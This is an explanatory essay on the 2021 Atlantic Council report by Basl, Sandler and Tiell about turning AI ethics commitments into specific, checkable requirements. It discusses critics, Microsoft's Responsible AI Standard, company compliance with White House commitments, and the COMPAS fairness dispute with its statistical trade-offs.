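# "Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics": Basl, Sandler and Tiell on justice and explainability

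## The report and the problem it addresses

*Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics* is a report of about twenty pages by the philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler and the consultant Steven Tiell. The GeoTech Center of the Atlantic Council, a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, published it on 5 August 2021. By then, many companies and public bodies had promised that their artificial intelligence (AI) would be fair, transparent and respectful of privacy, often without working out what those promises required of them, for example when a program turned down a loan application. Basl and colleagues propose a way to work this out.

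Basl, Sandler and Tiell write for businesses, nongovernmental organisations and government agencies that make commitments about AI and data ethics. They aim to show why it is important, and difficult, to turn general ethical concepts into guidance that people can act on. They also aim to analyse two of those concepts, justice and transparency, in detail, and to suggest strategies for developing specific guidance and then operationalising it, which means turning it into procedures and measures that somebody can check. The subtitle, *Justice and Explainability*, is slightly inaccurate, because the second concept is transparency, a general term for making a decision system open to understanding or checking. Explainability is only one of the four forms of transparency that the chapter on it covers.

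Basl and Sandler were both professors at Northeastern University, where Sandler directed the Ethics Institute. Tiell worked at Accenture, a consulting company, and held a nonresident fellowship at the GeoTech Center. The title page lists him third, but the list of contributors inside identifies Basl and Sandler as authors and Tiell as contributing editor. Northeastern's own notice, *New Ethics Institute/Atlantic Council Report on Building AI and Data Ethics Capacity*, names only the two philosophers. The report belongs to *Data Ethics*, a joint project of the Ethics Institute and Accenture. Accenture sells advice on responsible product development, which the report urges organisations to invest in, but the report's argument doesn't depend on Accenture's business interest.

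### The spread of AI principles

Most of the statements that worried Basl and colleagues were only a few years old. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reported that at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, analysed 84 such documents and found that 88% were published after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Twenty came from the United States, and no African or South American country had produced one of its own.

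The 84 documents shared many principles, though no single principle appeared in all of them. Transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Basl and colleagues sort the common concepts into three groups. Some concern the privacy, autonomy and access to services of individuals affected by AI. Others concern society, such as justice, democratic institutions and the social good. The rest concern the technical systems, which people should understand well enough to explain their decisions and hold someone accountable for them. Basl and colleagues take the overlap as a sign of progress in understanding what responsible AI involves.

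That is a generous reading of the evidence. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents agreed on the names of the principles but disagreed widely about what each one meant, why it mattered, to whom it applied and how to put it into effect. Some of the agreement also comes from the method of counting, since a document could count towards "justice and fairness" by mentioning any of more than a dozen ideas, from equality to diversity to redress. Under transparency, some documents called for developers to disclose source code, others the limitations of a system, and others their investments in AI. The remedies also varied with the issuer. Most proposals for audits came from data protection offices and non-profits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Mittelstadt warned against celebrating a consensus that hides political disagreement of this kind.

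Basl and colleagues can concede most of this. Their argument depends only on the weaker claim that people broadly agree on which topics matter, and the disagreement about meaning is the problem they set out to address.

### A cheap first step and two harder tasks

The report's central claim is that adopting principles is the easy part. Basl and colleagues describe it as "relatively low cost and low commitment", since an organisation can publish an aspirational document without changing anything it does. They identify two harder tasks. The organisation has to specify the content of its commitments, meaning what justice, privacy or transparency requires in the particular setting where it uses AI. It also has to build the capacity to meet those requirements, which takes people with different kinds of expertise, sustained effort, and possibly changes to existing processes.

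Basl and colleagues observe that by 2021 regulators had given organisations little firm guidance on these tasks. They predict that the public will continue to expect more than the law requires, because technology moves faster than legislation. Complying with the law therefore does not determine what a company's commitment to fairness requires.

Basl, Sandler and Tiell argue that an organisation's principles amount to "ethics washing" if it skips the harder work of specifying what they commit it to. The term ordinarily describes a company that adopts ethical statements for appearance, with no intention of changing its conduct. They also apply it to sincere companies that never specify their commitments, because their conduct stays the same while the statement still makes them look better. Good intentions are therefore no defence against the charge. This broader use also blurs a distinction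 that an outsider might care about, between a firm that doesn't know how to keep its word and a firm that never meant to.

Basl, Sandler and Tiell also appeal to self-interest, arguing that harmful uses of AI will continue and that customers, employees and policy makers will see an industry that breaks its own promises. The report gives no evidence of how often this happens. Basl and colleagues list systems that produced biased or discriminatory results, but they do not show that the organisations responsible had already adopted principles. The list therefore shows that AI can go wrong, but not how far unspecified principles are to blame.

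Writers on AI ethics were still making the same complaint five years later. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) attributes the gap between principles and practice to frameworks that rarely give operational detail on tasks such as curating data or monitoring a system after release. Over those five years, AI developers set up "responsible AI" and "AI safety" programmes, with benchmarks, incident reporting and review boards. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) says the gap persists even so, although the works it cites for this date from 2021 to 2024. Both papers make the point as background, so they show that researchers still accept the diagnosis but add little new evidence for it.

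### Norms and normative content

Basl and colleagues call the missing piece *normative content*. They distinguish two uses of the word "norm", which can mean what people ordinarily do (the descriptive use) or what they ought to do (the prescriptive use). Suppose that most lenders reject applicants with a form letter that gives no reasons. Giving no reasons is then the norm in the descriptive sense, but whether lenders owe their applicants reasons remains an open question. A bank that defends itself by pointing to industry practice has answered only the descriptive question. That answer doesn't help, because people ask for ethical AI where they think current practice is bad.

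Normative content is guidance on what individuals, groups and organisations ought to do. It consists of a general principle and what that principle requires in a given context. For a lender, the principle "We treat applicants fairly" might require "We give every applicant we reject the main reasons, in language they can follow." A company that has published only the principle still needs to specify what the principle requires. Basl and colleagues hold that such guidance ultimately rests on the values of society and of the organisation, and they warn that values can conflict.

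Basl, Sandler and Tiell use "normative content" slightly inconsistently. Their stated objectives place operationalising after the normative content, but they later count "context-specific operationalization" as part of it. This matters little if readers distinguish what an organisation ought to do from how anyone would check that it has done so. The Atlantic Council's web version (2021) creates a bigger problem for readers by omitting the box in which the PDF defines the term.

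### Munn's harsher verdict

A year later, in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), Luke Munn, a media scholar at Western Sydney University, reached the much bleaker conclusion that ethical principles for AI fail to reduce its harms in any meaningful sense. He calls the principles meaningless because terms such as "fairness" and "sustainability" are so contested that a company can define them to fit whatever it has already decided to build. He calls them isolated because the AI industry and computer science education mostly ignore ethics. He calls them toothless because companies face no consequences for violating them. One of his examples is the external council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI projects, which had no power to veto any of them.

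Munn also cites two studies that provide a kind of evidence the Atlantic Council report lacks. In one, McNamara and colleagues told software developers and students to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, and found no discernible difference between their decisions and those of a control group. In the other, Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed people at five companies developing AI. All the participants agreed that ethics was important, but all said their development practices did not take it into account. Five companies is a small sample, but the two results are consistent.

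These findings fit either diagnosis, however. A reminder of the code should change nothing whether general principles are useless in themselves or become useful only once someone has specified them. An experiment comparing a general code with detailed requirements for the task at hand would help distinguish the two views.

Munn agrees with Basl and colleagues that the key terms have many meanings and that published principles have changed too little, but they draw different conclusions. Munn sees the contested meanings as a reason to put the effort elsewhere. He thinks that operationalising the principles may prove "difficult or even impossible", because they compete with one another and each is hard to translate into product features. Basl and colleagues accept both obstacles, but they deny that the problem is strictly technical and expect the work of specification to be continuous. They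 conclude that somebody has to choose the meaning that suits the context and defend the choice.

Munn also claims that work on principles is dangerous because it draws money and expertise away from better projects. This is the weakest part of his case. He gives no figures, and no reason to think that a company that stopped writing principles would spend the savings on auditing. As alternatives, he recommends consulting the communities most harmed by AI, auditing systems, and documenting datasets and models, and he praises research that breaks "ethics" down into measurable goals. Basl and colleagues also recommend audits and engagement with affected communities, and breaking a broad value down into something measurable is very close to what they mean by operationalising it.

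Munn came closer still in an interview that Hendrix (2022) published as *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*. Mark Hansen of Columbia University asked whether it was fruitless for a professional association to have a code. Munn said it was not, and called a code "good as a starting point" provided that the members agree on what its terms mean for them. He suggested that for a group of engineers, transparency might mean showing users how a system reaches its decisions, which is a small example of normative content.

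The one complaint the report doesn't answer is that ethics principles lack enforcement. Under its procedure, an organisation interprets its own promises and decides how to judge whether it has kept them. Basl and colleagues want ethicists and affected communities to take part, which would make a self-serving interpretation harder to get away with, but they describe no penalty for an organisation that excludes these groups. Munn wants any system of accountability to be backed by lawsuits, fines and bans.

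### The 2019 guide and the reception of the report

Sandler and Basl had already written about who should do the interpreting. *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (2019), which they produced with Accenture, is a guide to the questions an organisation must answer before it sets up an ethics committee. In a 2021 article from the university's news service, *Why do companies struggle with ethical artificial intelligence?*, Basl said that the guide covers "how to build the oversight capacity to do ethics" and that the later report describes "part of the job of that ethical capacity". Of the two harder tasks, the guide addresses capacity and the report mainly addresses content, although the report closes with a list of ways to build capacity.

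The early notices were friendly, and several came from organisations connected with the report. The Atlantic Council's *Report launch* (2021), the page for an online event on 23 September, calls the report "groundbreaking" and places it in "the justice domain". Justice here is a value that applies to lending, welfare and health care as much as to courts and prisons. The most independent notice is Kaushik's (2021) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics*, which retells the argument approvingly without testing it. Kaushik called the report a "much-needed guide" and thought it would help both organisations struggling to write principles and those trying to get a framework running.

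The Northeastern article is more informative because Basl comments directly on companies. He thought most of them meant well and had developed decent formal measures of fairness and bias, but that they could not tell which measure would achieve their aims. He said the report gives them a process to go through but "doesn't tell them how to do any particular thing". He named Microsoft as a company with a good approach "on paper".

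One caption in that article wrongly says that the new research "recommends federal regulations" to help companies articulate their values. In the report, Basl and colleagues note the lack of regulatory guidance, but the measures they list are for organisations to take themselves or with each other. The idea of federal action comes from the interview, where Basl and Sandler suggested that an agency such as the Federal Communications Commission or the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau might step in. Basl also predicted there that "regulation is going to have to come," but he did not propose what the rules should contain.

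## How a general principle becomes a requirement that can be checked

Basl and colleagues set out five steps that lead from an abstract value to a requirement somebody can check:

1. An organisation names the foundational value it wants to protect, such as respect for persons.
2. It identifies the ethical concept that expresses this value in its own field, such as autonomy.
3. It adopts a general principle that tells people how to honour the concept.
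4. It states what the principle commits it to in a particular use.
5. It specifies how it will judge whether it has kept that commitment.

Basl, Sandler and Tiell use informed consent in medicine as their model case. The foundational value is respect for patients and research subjects, which in medicine mainly means respecting their autonomy. People have rights over themselves, so doctors should not deceive them, manipulate them or be overly paternalistic. Autonomy supports the principle that doctors and researchers need a person's informed consent, which bioethicists break into three conditions. Disclosure means giving the person clear, accurate and relevant information. Comprehension means presenting it in a form the person can understand. Voluntariness means that the person decides without coercion or undue influence.

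A doctor still couldn't act on these conditions without knowing how much a patient must grasp to meet the standard of comprehension, and how to give a professional opinion without pressuring the patient. Hospital ethics committees, professional bodies and institutional review boards (the committees that approve research on human subjects) work out these details as concrete practices, such as giving information in the patient's primary language and not obscuring the risks.

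The example is least developed at the fifth step, because Basl and colleagues list practices but no measure of success. A hospital might, for instance, ask patients to explain the main risks in their own words and record how many can. Without such a test, it could give every patient a well-translated leaflet and never learn that half of them had misunderstood it.

The requirements of consent also depend on the setting. An unconscious patient in an emergency department can't understand or agree to treatment, so a hospital that applied the consent rule literally would have to let her die. In Northeastern University's 2019 guide to ethics committees, Sandler and Basl address this case by appealing to the values behind the rule. Respect for a person's life often justifies life-saving treatment without consent, but if the patient has left a valid advance directive refusing treatment, respect for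 her autonomy may take precedence. A committee that knew the rule but not the reason for it would have to treat both patients alike. Knowing the values doesn't settle a case automatically, because someone still has to weigh life against autonomy.

Basl and colleagues draw five lessons for AI. Principles need to be specified, and this requires combining different kinds of expertise. Specification often means clarifying the underlying values, and its result can differ significantly between contexts. The work also never finishes. Medicine, for example, is still refining informed consent decades after adopting it.

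The 2019 guide has a shorter chain of three links: foundational values, core principles, and "substantive content and deliberative resources". The last link covers everything an ethics committee needs to decide whether a project satisfies a principle. If a firm has promised to explain its decisions, for example, the committee must settle whether a list of factors is enough, and whether customers can discuss the decision with a person. The 2021 version inserts the ethical concept between value and principle, and it separates the commitment from the test of success. The second change matters more. One standard that Sandler and Basl suggested in 2019 was whether an impartial citizen would think the organisation had done due diligence. A committee can always argue that it passed that test, but this is harder once the organisation has written down how it will evaluate a specific commitment.

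### Who does the work

Sandler and Basl recommend five kinds of committee member: technical experts, ethicists, lawyers, specialists in the field of application (such as case workers in a social service agency) and citizens who can represent public concerns. They also suggest including somebody from outside the institution, who is free of its pressures, as committees that oversee animal and stem-cell research often do. To help members raise objections even when acting on them would hurt the organisation, they suggest banning retaliation and keeping individual votes anonymous. A poor choice of members can end a committee. In 2019 Google announced the council that Munn criticised, then scrapped it a week later after employees opposed some of its members, as Northeastern University's news service reported.

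The guide leaves open where the committee should sit and how much power it should have. A committee might belong to one department or be separate from all of them. It might review only sensitive projects, such as those that use facial recognition or collect information about children. Its power could range from giving advice that a product team can ignore to halting a launch until the team has fixed the problem, although Sandler and Basl think that this much authority may suit only projects with wide effects. They also want someone to audit the committee, for example by having outsiders observe its meetings or submitting test cases to see how it rules.

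Sandler and Basl admit that no data or AI ethics committee yet had an established record of working well, so they borrow from committees in other fields. The closest precedent is the oversight of human embryonic stem cell research in the United States. In 2001 the federal government restricted funding for this research but issued no guidance on its distinctive ethical problems. The National Academies, which advise the country on science, convened experts and stakeholders to write guidelines, which led to a system of oversight committees that no federal rule required.

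By 2021 the committee was one of several recommended measures. Basl and colleagues also recommend responsible innovation officers, channels for employees to raise concerns, engagement with affected communities, in-house ethicists and social scientists, and ethics training. They want product teams to include legal, ethical and social perspectives from an early stage, followed by audits and risk assessments, and organisations to share what they learn with others in their industry. They note that many organisations were already trying such measures, but they don't report which ones worked.

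### The limits of the comparison with medicine

Informed consent shows that a profession can turn an abstract value into working rules, but companies that develop AI may not be able to do the same. Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that principles shaped medical ethics because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

Doctors share a common aim, the health of the patient, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI development has no equivalent of the patient, and companies owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's 1847 code was paternalistic, and respect for patients' autonomy became more important later, partly in response to scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no comparable account of what a good developer does.

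Medicine's other two advantages are institutional. It has developed and tested methods for translating principles into practice, including ethics review, accreditation and case precedents. Doctors also face penalties such as losing their licence or being sued for malpractice, whereas software engineers can usually keep working after a professional association expels them.

Mittelstadt adds that people can agree on a principle without agreeing on the requirements derived from it, so each step of the translation needs its own justification. Even if everyone agrees that AI should be fair, a bank can't cite that agreement to defend its own definition of fairness. Basl and colleagues can accept this point, and their five steps make it easier to act on, because a critic can say which step she rejects.

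Basl, Sandler and Tiell don't answer Mittelstadt's wider argument. Judging by what they propose, they could contribute most on methods, since they offer a five-step procedure and a committee to run it, although nobody has yet proved that it works. They could also help professional norms develop, but slowly. The 2019 guide calls for shared case studies, precedents and detailed standards, but it also calls for committees to keep their deliberations fairly confidential and protect intellectual property, which will limit how many precedents become public.

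Their proposals do very little about common aims. The guide tells private companies to consider their fiduciary responsibilities when they set ethical standards, so the committee's own criteria still contain the conflict between profit and the public interest. Accountability is also mostly missing, which was Munn's complaint too. A committee that can stop a launch does constrain the company, but the company can take that power back. The stem-cell committees show that oversight can spread without a federal mandate, but an outside body convened the people who wrote those guidelines.

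Mittelstadt goes further: he wants binding accountability structures and suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He also cites a meta-analysis which found that a code of ethics affects behaviour only when an organisation embeds it in its culture and actively enforces it. This finding supports Basl and colleagues' emphasis on organisational capacity, and suggests that even a perfectly specified commitment will change little if nobody enforces it.

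### Ranking values instead of fixing requirements

Tiell, the contributing editor of the 2021 report, later proposed a looser tool with Pesce Ares. *Principles to practice* (Tiell and Pesce Ares 2022) recommends that teams guide their decisions with "value spectrums", which use a greater-than sign to rank one value above another, as in "Minimize harm > Maximize value" and "Collect relevant data > Anything/everything possible". The idea comes from the *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (2001), in which programmers stated their priorities. The spectrums do not prescribe a correct answer. Tiell and Pesce Ares care less about the decision itself than about the deliberation behind it, which should ideally involve many stakeholders.

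A product team would probably find the spectrums easier to use than a chain of five steps, and they make trade-offs explicit. But the result can't be checked. If two teams discuss data collection equally carefully, and one decides to collect almost nothing and the other almost everything, neither has broken a commitment. Tiell and Pesce Ares aren't always this flexible, since they say that a company that values its stakeholders above its shareholders should always put minimising harm ahead of short-term revenue. They also reuse the 2021 report's executive summary almost word for word, including its call for measurable commitments, which the spectrums don't provide.

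The two approaches could still work together. A spectrum might help a team decide which of two conflicting values should give way, provided the team then writes down its decision and how anyone could check whether it has complied.

### Microsoft's programme

In 2021, Basl told Northeastern University's news service that Microsoft had a good approach "on paper" because it recognised the need to operationalise its principles, had an ethics board to advise on this, and employed researchers on core ethical issues in AI. The following June, Microsoft (2022) released the second version of its *Responsible AI Standard*, the rules that its product teams must follow. Microsoft (2022) explained in a blog post that the Standard breaks each principle into goals and each goal into requirements, then matches tools to particular requirements.

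The transparency principle, as worded in Microsoft's *Principles and approach*, is that "AI systems should be understandable." One goal under it covers systems whose output informs decisions by or about people. For each such system, a team must do the following:

- identify the people who will use the output to make decisions, and the people subject to those decisions
- design the system so that both groups can understand its intended uses, interpret its behaviour and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much
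- choose a method, with metrics or rubrics, for evaluating whether these people can interpret the output "reasonably well"
- set criteria for release, run the evaluation and document the results
- if the system misses the criteria, consult the designated reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it

This is close to what Basl and colleagues ask for, and it includes the fifth step, which their medical example lacks. However, Microsoft lets each team define its own pass mark, and if a system falls short, the Standard requires a plan but does not explicitly ban release. Similarly, under one of the fairness goals, teams document any minimum level of performance they set for all demographic groups and the largest acceptable difference between groups, but the Standard sets neither number. A single number would make little sense for products as different as speech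 recognition and facial recognition. But this flexibility also means that two products can satisfy the same requirement at very different levels of quality.

The programme has since grown. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the company has rewritten the Standard, with one chapter on the AI it develops and another on AI from other companies that it deploys. Core requirements apply to all models, platforms and applications. Further requirements apply in particular scenarios, such as agents that carry out tasks for a user or chatbots to which people may become emotionally attached. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. It also supported more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", meaning uses that could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant injury or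 restrict human rights.

The division into core and scenario requirements fits the lesson that what a principle requires depends on the context. Microsoft has also revised the Standard repeatedly since the first version in 2019, as one would expect if the work never finishes. But the review figures are Microsoft's own, and they don't show how often a review stopped or changed a product. The company says it developed the new Standard with more than 80 employees from over 30 teams, whereas Sandler and Basl wanted citizens to take part in ethical oversight.

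Microsoft faces some pressure from outside. It analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting the Standard, which bears out Basl's prediction that regulation would come. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) adds that products including Microsoft 365 Copilot are certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such certification gives an outsider some say over whether a company follows its own procedures, but it doesn't show that the people affected by a system can understand it.

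### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

Microsoft was also one of 16 companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024 on AI safety, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the companies had kept them. The commitments did not state what would count as fulfilling them, so the researchers first broke the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

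The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which signed about a year after most of the others, came last with 13.3%. The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model and that a thief could copy. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this measure.

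A zero means only that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence. Just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures private. The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. They also can't show whether the commitments changed what a company did.

The scoring process is better evidence for Basl and colleagues' argument. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements, about a quarter. Wang and colleagues identify ambiguous wording as a core reason, along with differences in how much detail companies published. Some promises were so broad that almost any effort would satisfy them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of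 child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. These are the fourth and fifth steps of the procedure Basl and colleagues proposed.

Precise wording was not enough to secure good results, however. One of the most concrete commitments was to reward outsiders for finding flaws in AI systems. Half of the companies scored zero on it, even though they have an obvious reason to advertise such rewards, since nobody will claim one without knowing it exists. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps them sell those models.

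## Justice: which principle applies where, and what an algorithm cannot settle

Basl and colleagues base justice on the equal worth and political standing of people. A law, institution or algorithm is unjust when it fails to embody those values, so their most general principle is that social, economic and political systems should respect and value everyone equally.

Basl, Sandler and Tiell divide the more specific principles of justice into three forms. Procedural justice concerns how a system works, for example whether it applies the same rules to every applicant. Distributive justice concerns outcomes, such as who ends up with credit or medical care. Recognition justice concerns how a system represents people. A filter that misclassifies speech patterns associated with African Americans as hate speech raises a problem of recognition justice.

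Basl and colleagues are pluralists about these principles. Equality of opportunity is often crucial in schooling, equal participation in politics, priority for the worst off in some social services, and just deserts (reward according to merit) in innovation. They therefore ask which principles fit a given setting and what those principles require there, rather than which one is correct. To find out, an organisation should consider the law, its own mission and products, the people it affects, the causes of injustice in its field, and the complaints people have made about similar systems.

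### A lender and a welfare agency

Two hypothetical cases show how a commitment to justice can lead to different duties. A private financial firm must at least commit to nondiscrimination, equal treatment and equal access. It must not treat applicants differently because of characteristics irrelevant to their suitability for the service. In practice, it might encourage applications from diverse communities, explain its rejections and take part in regular audits. If the field has a history of discrimination, the firm may also owe reparative justice, meaning some repair of past wrongs. If the firm has a social mission, it may have to benefit the worst off.

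A public social service agency starts with more duties, because it answers to the public and exists partly to help particular groups. It too must not discriminate, but it may also have to ensure access and benefit the worst off. Basl and colleagues suggest a presumption of eligibility, which treats access as a right rather than a privilege. The agency might therefore offer appeals, help people apply, and seek out those who qualify but haven't applied.

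Suppose an applicant forgets to attach a payslip. A lender can treat everyone equally by rejecting every incomplete form, but an agency that presumes applicants are eligible would have to ask for the payslip. Software that rejects incomplete forms could therefore be acceptable at the lender but unjust at the agency.

In the lender's case, a postcode may help to predict default and also track race. Basl and colleagues don't say whether it would then count as "irrelevant", or whether the lender may use it. Neither case reaches the last step of their procedure. Both organisations would hold audits, but Basl and colleagues don't say what result would count as failing one.

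Principles can also conflict within a single case. Giving priority to historically disadvantaged people can mean giving up identical treatment, for instance. Basl and colleagues accept such compromises on four conditions:

- The organisation identifies all the principles of justice relevant to the situation.
- The communities most affected take part in identifying them.
- The organisation considers all the principles that apply, as far as possible.
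- The importance of other considerations of justice in that context justifies the compromise.

Under the last condition, a bank could relax equal treatment for the sake of people it used to exclude, but not because equal treatment costs too much. However, the conditions include no method for judging which consideration is more important, and the report's main example depends on that judgment.

### The COMPAS dispute

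COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica tested it on defendants in Broward County, Florida, which used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. It then matched them to criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

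Scores run from 1 to 10, and the developer labels 1 to 4 "low". ProPublica treated any higher score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. It had enough follow-up data to check this for 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. Its counts give these results:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
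| Reoffenders with a low-risk score (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| People with a higher-risk score who reoffended (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |
| All predictions that were correct (overall accuracy) | 64% | 67% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk score.

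The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score was unbiased because defendants labeled higher-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both races. Its researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan argued in 2016 that ProPublica's error rates differed because the two groups reoffended at different rates overall. ProPublica answered that the test might serve judges well but looked very different to defendants, particularly those it wrongly classified as future criminals.

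Correcting a mistake in ProPublica's data doesn't end the dispute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that the dataset included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The correction changes the predictive values substantially but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates.

Basl and colleagues side with ProPublica. They accept that COMPAS was about equally accurate for the two groups, and so treated them equally in one sense. But they judge, without giving an argument, that its overprediction of reoffending by Black defendants mattered more for justice in this context. They think a plausible cause is training data that reflects a history of overpolicing minority communities. They also fault COMPAS for ignoring other considerations, such as restitution.

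### Why COMPAS could not satisfy both sides

Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups. Half of group A and a quarter of group B will reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 150 |
| All the people it flags | 500 | 250 |
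| Non-reoffenders it flags by mistake | 200 | 100 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13.3% |

A flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either group, but a person who won't reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people there and wrongly flags more of them, out of a smaller number of non-reoffenders.

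The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the predictive value of a flag, and FNR and FPR the false negative and false positive rates. Then:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The tool correctly flags a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share it flags by mistake, and dividing that by 1 − *p* gives the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged. This rate is 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 40% for group A and 1/3 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 13.3% for group B. If two groups have the same predictive value and false negative rate but reoffend at different rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or catches no reoffenders.

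Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They wanted a score to be calibrated, so that, for example, 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% reoffend. They also wanted the average score of reoffenders to be the same in both groups, and likewise for non-reoffenders. All three conditions can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

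Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its reoffending rate *p*. If the average score is *y* for reoffenders and *x* for non-reoffenders, then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). Two groups with different reoffending rates can therefore have the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means prediction is perfect.

Basl and colleagues loosely describe the COMPAS trade-off as one between equal accuracy and equal error rates. More precisely, the conflict is between equal predictive value and equal error rates. ProPublica used similarly loose language when it wrote that COMPAS "correctly predicted" reoffending at roughly the same rate for both races. Its figures, 63% and 59%, are predictive values.

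A tool can have the same overall accuracy and error rates in two groups but different predictive values. If it misses 20% of reoffenders and wrongly flags 20% of non-reoffenders in each group, it is right 80% of the time in both, but its predictive value is 80% in group A (400 of the 500 people it flags) and 57% in group B (200 of 350). The tool in the table has equal predictive value in both groups, but its overall accuracy is 60% in group A and 80% in group B. A company that promises "equal accuracy" therefore has to say which measure will be equal.

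### Whether unequal false positive rates are unfair

Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), denies that unequal false positive rates show a score to be unfair. He imagines people who each hold a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and a forecaster who predicts heads whenever that chance is above one half. Hedden considers this fair because the forecaster uses the only relevant fact about each person.

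Now suppose the people are divided between two rooms. The north room has 100 people with 80% coins and 100 with 20% coins, while the south room has 100 with 60% coins and 100 with 40% coins. In each room, about 100 people will get tails. The forecaster will have wrongly predicted heads for about 20 of them in the north room and 40 in the south room, so the south room's false positive rate is double the north room's, even though the forecaster ignored which room people were in. Hedden concludes that, of the usual statistical criteria, only calibration could be a requirement of fairness.

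Robert Long, in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021), likewise argues that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant. One reason to agree is that a group's rate depends on who is in the group. If the Broward police arrested thousands more Black residents who posed little risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall, but nobody would be treated better.

Hedden and Long are right that unequal rates alone don't prove a score unfair. But the coins' chances of landing heads don't depend on how anyone has treated the people holding them, whereas ProPublica tested COMPAS against arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do. Predictions can also help cause the outcomes they predict. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who points out that a lender makes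 default more likely by labelling a borrower a risk and charging more for the loan.

The stakes also differ, since a wrong forecast does not harm the coin's owner, while a wrong risk score can help keep a person in jail. Basl and colleagues apply justice to whole systems and not only to predictions, so they can ask whether the county distributes wrongful detention fairly. Hedden's argument does not answer that question, because it is about the fairness of the predictions.

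But if overpolicing distorts the arrest records, it also distorts ProPublica's false positive rates, because ProPublica counted everyone without a new arrest as a non-reoffender. And if the county equalised the rates by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, two people with the same risk would be treated differently because of their race. The gap in error rates is a better reason to examine what courts do with the score than to have programmers equalise the rates. A county could respond to high scores with supervision and support instead of detention, which would make mistakes less harmful without setting different cut-offs by race.

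### What an algorithm cannot settle

Basl and colleagues argue that programmers are limited in what they can achieve alone, partly because justice provides no single function for a system to maximise and no fixed ranking of principles. A design that is just in one setting may be unjust in another, so someone who knows the setting has to choose which principles apply.

The other limit applies even after they have chosen. The necessary data may not exist, or collecting them may be unethical. A lender that doesn't record race can't directly compare its error rates for Black and white applicants. Some considerations may also be impossible to express mathematically, such as whether a welfare claimant received a respectful hearing. And justice sometimes requires a person to take responsibility for a decision, a requirement that improving the software can't meet.

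They therefore expect many just systems to combine people and algorithms, with the software supporting social workers, admissions officers or doctors without replacing them. They think justice may rule out AI altogether in some cases, even where it is more accurate or efficient. For example, justice might require trial by a jury of one's peers even if an algorithm could separate the guilty from the innocent more reliably.

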